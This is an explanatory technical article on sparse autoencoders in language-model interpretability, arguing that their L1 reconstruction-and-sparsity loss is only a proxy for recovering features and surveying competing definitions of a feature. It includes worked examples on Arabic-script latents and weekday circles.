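# Why the sparse autoencoder training loss is only a proxy for finding features

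## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what is it meant to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts the numbers from one of that network's layers into a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and rebuilds the original numbers from those few. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a bug in code. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its output by working out what its parts do.

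The standard form of the method comes from two papers by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a very small language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a later, routine use in which researchers take transcripts where a model behaved worryingly, look up which SAE units were active, and use those units to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose.

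### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Some activations are the outputs of neurons, the simple units in a part of each layer called the MLP. Others come from the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

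Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their own small model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A concept might instead correspond to a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues used their SAE to find a direction for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens that activate the SAE unit for this direction. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and anyone examining neurons individually would have missed it. When the researchers looked for Arabic among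 the twenty inputs that most excite each of the model's 512 neurons, they found only one neuron with an Arabic example, and it had just one.

The usual explanation for why a network spreads its concepts out like this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a unit of meaning or computation in the network, though researchers disagree about any more exact definition. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more if the angles only need to be close to right angles. Directions that are not exactly at right angles interfere, since a reading along one picks up a little of whatever lies along the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions under which superposition is workable. The network must tolerate some interference, and the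 features must be sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, so most of the possible interference never occurs.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny artificial networks but were cautious about real ones, and later results on neurons support that caution. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of Inception v1, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative firing, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition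 in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE. The case for SAEs on neurons is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, but the case for SAEs on the residual stream has changed little.

### Searching for a dictionary

Suppose that the hypothesis holds. An interpretability researcher then has millions of activations and would like to know which directions they are made of, and how much of each direction every activation contains. In symbols, the aim is to write each activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

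$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the directions, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of direction $i$ in this particular activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the search for it is dictionary learning, a problem much older than language models.

When there are more directions than dimensions, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many combinations give the same $\mathbf{x}$. To choose among them, the researcher looks for a sparse combination, meaning one in which nearly all the amounts are zero. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

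Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms but chose the SAE, a cruder approximation, partly because it can handle very large datasets (they used 8 billion activations). They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract structure from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like the model's MLP layers, so its ability to extract structure should be similar to theirs.

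### The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, symbol by symbol

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They multiplied them all by a single constant so that their average squared length equaled $D$, the number of dimensions. The SAE then works in two steps.

The encoder computes an amount for each of $F$ hidden units:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right).$$

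Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for unit $i$. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching number in $\mathbf{x}$ and adds the results, so it is large when the activation points in the same direction as the weights. The learned bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts this total, and a negative bias acts as a threshold. ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, which switches the unit off.

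The decoder rebuilds the activation from these amounts:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}.$$

$\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction that unit $i$ adds to the copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

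$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \big(R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{x})\big) \text{ over all activations } \mathbf{x}.$$

The two parts of the loss are

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2\; f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

$R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the amounts of all active units, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the error. The researchers really want to minimize L0, the number of active units, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty instead.

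For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three units. Each unit has a decoder direction of length 1 and encoder weights equal to that direction. Every encoder bias is −0.5, the decoder offset is zero, and the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3,\ 0.4)$.

| Unit | Direction | Total before ReLU | Amount after ReLU | Added to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) |
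| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 − 0.32 − 0.5 = −2.62 | 0 | nothing |

The copy is (2.5, 0). It misses by 0.5 in one dimension and 0.4 in the other, so the reconstruction error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss is 2.91. A different SAE might give unit 1 the amount 3 and unit 2 the amount 0.4. Its copy would be perfect, but its penalty would be 3.4, so the less accurate copy with one active unit has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 0.91 for one unit and 0.68 for two, so the perfect copy has the lower loss. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the loss favors representing this activation with one unit or two.

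The factor $\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its units. Without it, halving the encoder weights and bias of unit 1 would reduce its amount from 2.5 to 1.25, and doubling its decoder direction to (2, 0) would keep the copy at (2.5, 0). The penalty would halve, and repeating this would shrink it towards zero while just as many units stayed active. Templeton and colleagues call this "cheating" the penalty. With the factor, the amount of 1.25 is multiplied by the decoder direction's length of 2, which gives 2.5 again, so the penalty doesn't change. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had prevented the same rescaling by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe moving the length into the penalty as probably the most important change to the training recipe since then. After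 training, the researchers can rescale each unit so that its decoder direction has length 1, without changing any copy.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 and trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Later work has varied the method considerably, but the L1 form remains the textbook one, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives it as the example of an SAE objective.

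### Latents and features

Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for the meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions and for the hidden units of the SAE. This is convenient when the hidden units match those concepts, but it assumes the match that the SAE is meant to achieve. A hidden unit of an SAE is better called a latent. An SAE has as many latents as the researcher chooses, whereas a feature is supposed to exist in the language model whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it.

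In the largest of the three SAEs, about 65% of the latents, or some 22 million, never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they did not represent Claude 3 Sonnet's features, however we define those features. Another latent in the same SAE does seem to match something in the model. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

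Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They leaned slightly towards the first view because SAEs trained on two models with different random starting points learned similar latents. For instance, the Arabic-script latents from the two SAEs had a correlation of 0.91.

### The missing measure of success

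Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition in which a person could describe the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on later layers, with the two descriptions fitting together. They also wanted the features to collectively explain a good part of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The reconstruction error in the loss has some bearing on this last criterion, but it measures distance between vectors and doesn't take predictions into account. The loss has no term for intelligibility or for effects on later layers.

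Because SAE training doesn't use a latent's effects on the model's predictions, researchers can use those effects as an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script latent's contribution from a short passage on which it was active, the model's predictions got worse on every token in Arabic script. This is real evidence for that latent, but it tests only one latent after training and doesn't show how to score a whole dictionary.

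Most machine learning projects have a score that measures how good a result is. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for one that would work for dictionaries and found nothing satisfactory. Their first candidate, taken from information theory, was the total information in the autoencoder and the data, which the best dictionary would minimise. This total did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of latents active per token scored better than sparser runs, simply because they reconstructed the data more accurately.

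So the researchers relied on a combination of four signals. They inspected latents by hand to see whether they made sense. They tracked firing density, meaning how many latents were alive and on what share of tokens each one fired. They monitored the reconstruction error. They also ran the method on toy models, artificial cases where they knew the right answer in advance. The first two signals require judgement, and the researchers admit that theirs was unreliable. Some latents looked like nonsense until somebody studied them for longer, and much about the densities remained unexplained. The reconstruction error is already one of the two terms in the loss, so it can hardly serve as an independent test of it.

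Templeton and colleagues (2024) worked with a far bigger model and had the same problem. They write that "it isn't really clear what the 'ground truth' objective is", and that their loss is "only a proxy" for interpretability, which is what they care about. They do not know how to weigh reconstruction error against sparsity, or how to tell whether they have chosen well. They defend the proxy because, at $\lambda = 5$, dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. But they observed this only around one group of settings, and they say they have little confidence that the loss is the best one available.

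Anthropic's researchers nevertheless used this proxy to guide their work. A month before the paper came out, they reported that they were generally keen on any change to the training set-up that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, and conceded that this effort "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". They could not use the loss to choose the coefficient $\lambda$, because losses at different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable. In one of their small models, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 82 to about 9 and increased the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. They chose among such settings by judging which latents were most useful in later analysis, so the choice again depended on human judgement.

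*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same distinction two years later. The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovery of a given structure must be tested separately. This test is easy on synthetic data, because whoever generated the data specified the true directions in advance. For a real language model, nobody has a list of true directions or an agreed rule for what would belong on it.

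## What is a feature, and why is there no agreed definition to train against?

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour). The paper attributes this to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. Each definition would call for a different training objective, and so far none has given researchers a quantity they agree to optimise.

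### Three definitions from 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions. The broadest is that a feature is any function of the input. Suppose that a network has a direction $\mathbf{c}$ for cats and a direction $\mathbf{r}$ for cars, and that an activation contains the amounts $a$ and $b$ of them. Then

$$a\,\mathbf{c} + b\,\mathbf{r} = \tfrac{a+b}{2}(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{r}) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{r}).$$

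The right-hand side rebuilds the same activation from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Both are functions of the input, so both count as features, although the paper's objection is that they look like mixtures of features. An objective based on this definition could reward only accurate reconstruction, and both sides are equally accurate. An SAE breaks the tie through sparsity. When only a cat is present, the left side needs one unit and the right side needs two. But this relies on an assumption about how often cats and cars appear together, which is not part of the definition.

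A narrower definition is that a feature is a property humans can interpret. The training objective would then be a person's rating of every latent. Researchers have partly automated this rating, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict where the latent will fire in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The score depends only on which text activates the latent, so a latent could score well and have no effect on what the network does.

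This definition also leaves out too much. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might discover an important chemical structure that scientists don't understand at first. *Toy Models of Superposition* would still call it a feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allows for such cases by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. But it also uses "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, so the difficulty remains.

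There is some evidence that latents do not match human concepts in practice. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared which latents were active before and after controlled changes to the meaning of texts. How large a change seemed to a human reader did not match how much the set of active latents changed. If each concept simply added its own latents to the set, larger changes in meaning should have produced larger changes in the set.

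*Toy Models of Superposition* uses the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper calls this "slightly circular", and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a network was large enough except by finding that its neurons no longer mixed features. Using this definition as an objective would mean training such a network and reading the features off its neurons.

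Bricken and colleagues later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but some neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a small calculation for a network with one neuron, which is either on or off. In their example, four equally common features never occur together, and each determines the next token.

- If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
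- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The example shows that removing superposition is not enough to give each feature its own neuron. It has fewer neurons than features, though, so it doesn't show what a network with unlimited neurons would do.

### Basic directions, working variables and convenient descriptions

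Bricken and colleagues describe features as a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex directions are built. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, gives a fuller definition, in which a true feature is a direction that encodes one reasonably clear quantity, plays a causal role in the network, and is in its most atomic form, so that an arbitrary mixture of two features does not count as a third. A training objective based on this definition would have to reward atomic features and penalise mixtures, which requires a test for telling them apart.

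Such a test is hard to find. One of the SAEs from 2023, with 512 latents, had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A wider one, with 16,384 latents, had one latent for "the" in mathematics such as complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the model's true features might be even finer. Till suspects instead that the network has one feature for "the" and others for the subject matter, and that a wide SAE has room to store their common combinations. Both explanations fit these latents.

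Perhaps a feature is a variable that the network uses in its computations. Barez and colleagues define a feature in a similar way, as a geometric structure in activation space that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Ronge and colleagues adopt two similar conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. If features are defined this way, the training objective would have to include effects on the network's output, which the standard SAE loss ignores.

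Causal tests can reject a candidate feature, but more than one candidate can pass. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures in the same model may also control refusal. Till's condition about atoms exists for a related reason, since a mixture of two causal directions also has causal effects. The results also depend on how researchers run the tests. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the open model Llama 3.1, they could steer the model with SAE latents, but the effects varied with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

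The remaining possibility, which Bricken and colleagues left open, is that features are a convenient description after the fact. In that case, an SAE has nothing to recover, and the objective should measure how short or how useful the description is. It also becomes unclear what finding all the features would mean. Templeton and colleagues believed that even their SAE with 34 million latents was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but, as Ronge and colleagues note, they did not say precisely what a complete set would be.

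### One script, several latents

The Arabic-script latent of 2023, which Bricken and colleagues call A/1/3450, is a good test of these definitions because Arabic script is easy to identify. Its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. Bricken and colleagues could therefore score every token for how likely it was to be Arabic script and compare the scores with the latent's activations.

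The latent is quite specific to Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it overall. The share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The latent also raises the probability of tokens that help to write Arabic, which fits the description.

But A/1/3450 misses some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", which works like "the" in English. Another latent, A/1/3134, fired on those five instead. An Arabic character also often takes up two tokens, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last one, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450 and the Arabic-script score was 0.74, which is substantial but far from perfect.

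The definition of a feature determines whether the two latents, one for "al-" and one for other Arabic text, count as one feature, two features or a fault in the SAE.

| If a feature is... | The two latents are... | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | two features | Every pattern of firing qualifies, so no latent can be at fault. |
| a property humans can interpret | two features, or one with a gap | "Arabic script" and "the Arabic article" both make sense, but "Arabic script except the article" is awkward. |
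| a property with its own neuron in a large enough network | undecided | Nobody has that network, and the small one has no neuron devoted to Arabic. |
| a basic direction | a fault, or two features | It is a fault if "al-" consists of "Arabic script" plus "article", and two features if "al-" is itself basic. |
| a variable the network computes with | two features, if later computation treats them differently | Removing A/1/3450 shows that it matters, but not whether the network keeps "al-" separate. |
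| a convenient description | neither right nor wrong | The choice depends on which description is shorter or more useful. |

If the latents are a fault, it is the kind that researchers call absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. The division within characters looks more like something the network needs for prediction. After the first token of a character, the network has to predict the token that completes it. After the last token, it has to predict the start of the next character, and the tokens that A/1/3450 promotes most include two that often begin an Arabic character. Distinguishing these two situations would help the network predict the next token, even though a human reader sees only Arabic script in both.

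### Weekdays on a circle

In the Arabic case, everyone could assume that a feature, like a latent, has one direction and one amount. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of $d_f$ numbers to some of the possible inputs. It also gives a test for whether such a list is one feature or several smaller ones.

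The test is whether some rotation and shift of the list splits it into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, in one of two ways. In the first, the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be. In the second, the feature is a mixture, meaning that $\mathbf{b}$ is zero on some share of the inputs and only $\mathbf{a}$ varies there. The breed of a dog might be an example, with one number for each breed and only one of them active at a time. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

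A continuous circle is irreducible. A point on it has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The points also don't concentrate on a line, as they would if one part were often absent.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that a shift can bring close to zero along any one direction. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

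The SAE loss does not reward representing a circle as one unit. Place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, starting at $(1, 0)$. The second day is then at $(0.62, 0.78)$. An SAE whose latents point along the axes needs two of them to reconstruct that day, with an L1 penalty of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40. An SAE with a separate latent for each day needs only one, with a penalty of 1. Both reconstruct the day perfectly, so the loss is lower with seven separate latents. That SAE has a latent for each day but none for the circle as a whole. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and Rager, 2026) calls this kind of solution tiling and contrasts it with a compact group of latents that together span the whole structure. Bhalla, Fel and Rager argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, and not only single directions, as its basic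 units.

Engels and colleagues recovered circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. The weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices.

They also tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the weekday's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have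 the circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

Later work has questioned whether the circle is a continuous variable. If it is, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as a late hour on Monday, and Engels and colleagues saw small shifts of that kind. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing a weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

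Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. They mostly moved activations towards the centre along one day's spoke. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently.

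This makes it harder to say what an SAE should find. The seven latents that minimise the loss describe the seven states well if only those states matter. But if the order of the days also matters, as the arithmetic experiments suggest for some models, seven unrelated latents leave out part of what the network uses. We can't use the statistical test to choose between these readings because it doesn't account for interventions, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge.

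### Do meanings have parts?

The idea of basic features resembles an old view in the philosophy of language that a word's meaning is made of simpler meanings. The meaning of "king", for example, might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether SAE latents could be these simpler meanings.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE's latents are parts of meaning, even though the SAE rebuilds each activation by adding them together. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips would be identical, and one could rebuild the words from a shared stock of them, but the strips would reflect only how the words were printed, not what they mean. Many latents are interpretable, which is better evidence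 that they are parts of meaning, so Grindrod looks at what they respond to.

In an SAE from 2023, four latents contribute noticeably to the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to the ending "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs that involve the body. Together they capture the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first carries nearly all of its meaning. Grindrod connects this with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else seems to pick out red by itself, so "coloured" was never a separate part. Treating features as present in different amounts makes the problem worse, because it is unclear what half the usual amount of "royal" would mean.

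Grindrod concludes that latents are more like additional words than parts of words, and calls sparsity "an imperfect proxy for meaning". This fits holism, the view that expressions get their meaning from their relations to one another. Words and latents would then belong to one network of similarities. The network needs a countable set of members, but there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaning halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning, although gradable words such as "tall" may be exceptions. The empty gaps between weekdays give this reply a little experimental support.

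If holism is right, a list of independently meaningful directions is the wrong thing to look for, and an objective should perhaps preserve the relations between activations instead. But the argument is about word meaning, and a latent that isn't part of any word's meaning could still be a variable in the network's computation.

### Missing definitions and missing labels

Sometimes researchers know exactly what they are looking for and lack only labelled examples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points, such as all the tokens in Arabic script. An SAE learns the concept to the extent that some latent or group of latents fires on the same data points as those in the human-labelled set. An objective is easy to write once someone has supplied that set.

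*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares how well two types of SAE match target concepts, each of which pairs a grammatical position with a word, such as "see" as the verb of the sentence. One type was supervised by an extra loss term that tied its latents to these concepts. The other was an ordinary SAE that keeps only its few most active latents. Both reconstructed the activations well, but only the supervised type matched the concepts closely.

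More labels would not settle what counts as a feature. Unicode makes Arabic script easy to label, and anyone can list the days of the week, but in both cases researchers still disagree about which of several well-labelled candidates the network uses as a unit.

Supervision also removes much of the reason for using an SAE. An objective built from a list of concepts can reward only what is on the list. Barez and colleagues make this point about models that must pass their computation through a fixed set of human concepts, and suggest that discovery methods may be more useful for safety, where the worry is often a failure nobody has thought of. Finding unlisted features requires an objective that works without labels, which must assume something about what features are like.

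## What does each term of the loss assume?

In 1996, Olshausen and Field used nearly the same two terms as the SAE loss to study vision, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Simple cells, which are neurons in the brain's primary visual cortex, respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field asked whether such responses would appear in any system that describes natural scenes with few active units. They wrote each image patch as a sum of learned patterns, and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on how much of each pattern was used. Trained on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, the system learned patterns much like the responses of simple cells.

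Olshausen and Field chose sparsity because they conjectured that any natural image can be built from a few elements of a large set. They tried three penalties on the amount $f$ of each element, $|f|$ (the L1 penalty), $\log(1+f^2)$ and $-e^{-f^2}$, and all three gave similar results. They also built artificial images from known patterns, and the method recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. They later examined the case that matters for SAEs, with more units than input dimensions, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

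### The loss as a most probable code

Neither term has to be taken as an arbitrary choice. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that minimising their sum amounts to finding the most probable explanation of the data under a particular account of where the data came from. For an SAE, that account begins with an activation that is a sum of features plus noise:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \text{noise}.$$

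Suppose that the noise in each dimension is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of an activation, given the amounts, then falls off with its squared distance from the sum:

$$p(\mathbf{x}\mid \mathbf{f}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i f_i\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose also that each amount comes independently from an exponential distribution of scale $b$, which is the average amount:

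$$p(f_i) = \frac{1}{b}\,e^{-f_i/b}, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

This second distribution is the prior, the probability of each amount before anyone sees the activation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of amounts given the activation is proportional to the product of the two expressions. The most probable amounts maximise that product, so they minimise its negative logarithm:

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i f_i\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i f_i + \text{constant}.$$

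Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ changes nothing about where the minimum lies, and gives

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}.$$

This is the SAE loss for one activation, with decoder directions of length 1. The coefficient $\lambda$ should be large when the noise is strong and small when features are typically large. For example, a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.5 and an average feature amount $b$ of 1 give $\lambda = 1$. In practice, SAE researchers don't measure $\sigma^2$ or $b$. They set $\lambda$ to get a useful number of active latents, so it may not fit the activations.

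The derivation finds the best amounts for a known dictionary. To find the dictionary itself, we should choose the directions that make the observed activations most probable, summing the probability over every possible set of amounts. Olshausen calls this sum computationally intractable and uses only the single most probable set instead, which is reasonable when the noise is small.

That shortcut leaves open the rescaling loophole that Templeton and colleagues later closed, so Olshausen and Field had to constrain the lengths of the directions, a step Olshausen calls "rather ad hoc". Olshausen also warns that learning the shape of the prior this way may lead to a flat one, because a flat prior always permits perfect reconstruction. A flat prior corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, which helps explain why Anthropic's researchers could not use the loss to choose $\lambda$.

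### What the activations would have to be like

Given the derivation, we can judge the loss by checking its assumptions about activations. The additive model assumes that a feature contributes the same direction whatever else is present, and that only its amount varies. Bhalla and colleagues point out that non-negative sums of such directions fill a cone. They describe an alternative in which concepts are points and each reconstruction is a weighted average of a few of them.

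The prior also treats the amounts of different features as independent. If "cat" and "whiskers" nearly always occur together, an accurate prior would make "whiskers" more probable once "cat" is present, but the L1 penalty on "whiskers" is the same either way. Two latents can still fire together when that improves the reconstruction. The independence assumption matters most when several codes reconstruct an activation equally well, because the loss is then lowest for the code with the smallest penalty.

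Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, extend the point from latents to tokens. The loss is computed separately for each token and then summed, so the corresponding prior treats every token's code as an independent draw from one distribution. Under that prior, the number of active latents should be about the same early and late in a text. But in two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy rose steadily with position in the text, and that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

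For image models, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore can't favour a latent that covers a whole object over latents that cover scattered pieces of it. When Mencattini and colleagues used a prior that links neighbouring patches, the SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. They had built links between neighbours into the synthetic data, so the result shows that a wrong prior can do harm, but not how much it does in real models.

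The exponential distribution describes sparse features poorly because it almost never produces an exact zero. It does make small activations common, with about 10% below a tenth of the average and only 5% above three times the average. But if activations came from this prior, all 34 million latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would be active on each token, and fewer than 300 were. The zeros arise because the researcher takes the single most probable code, and the most probable value for a small activation is often zero. A more accurate prior would give each feature some probability of being absent and a separate distribution of activations when it is present.

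A single $\lambda$ also implies the same scale $b$ for every latent, so a rare feature such as Arabic script has the same prior as a feature for ordinary English prose. Olshausen suggested fitting a separate scale to each unit, but the standard SAE loss doesn't.

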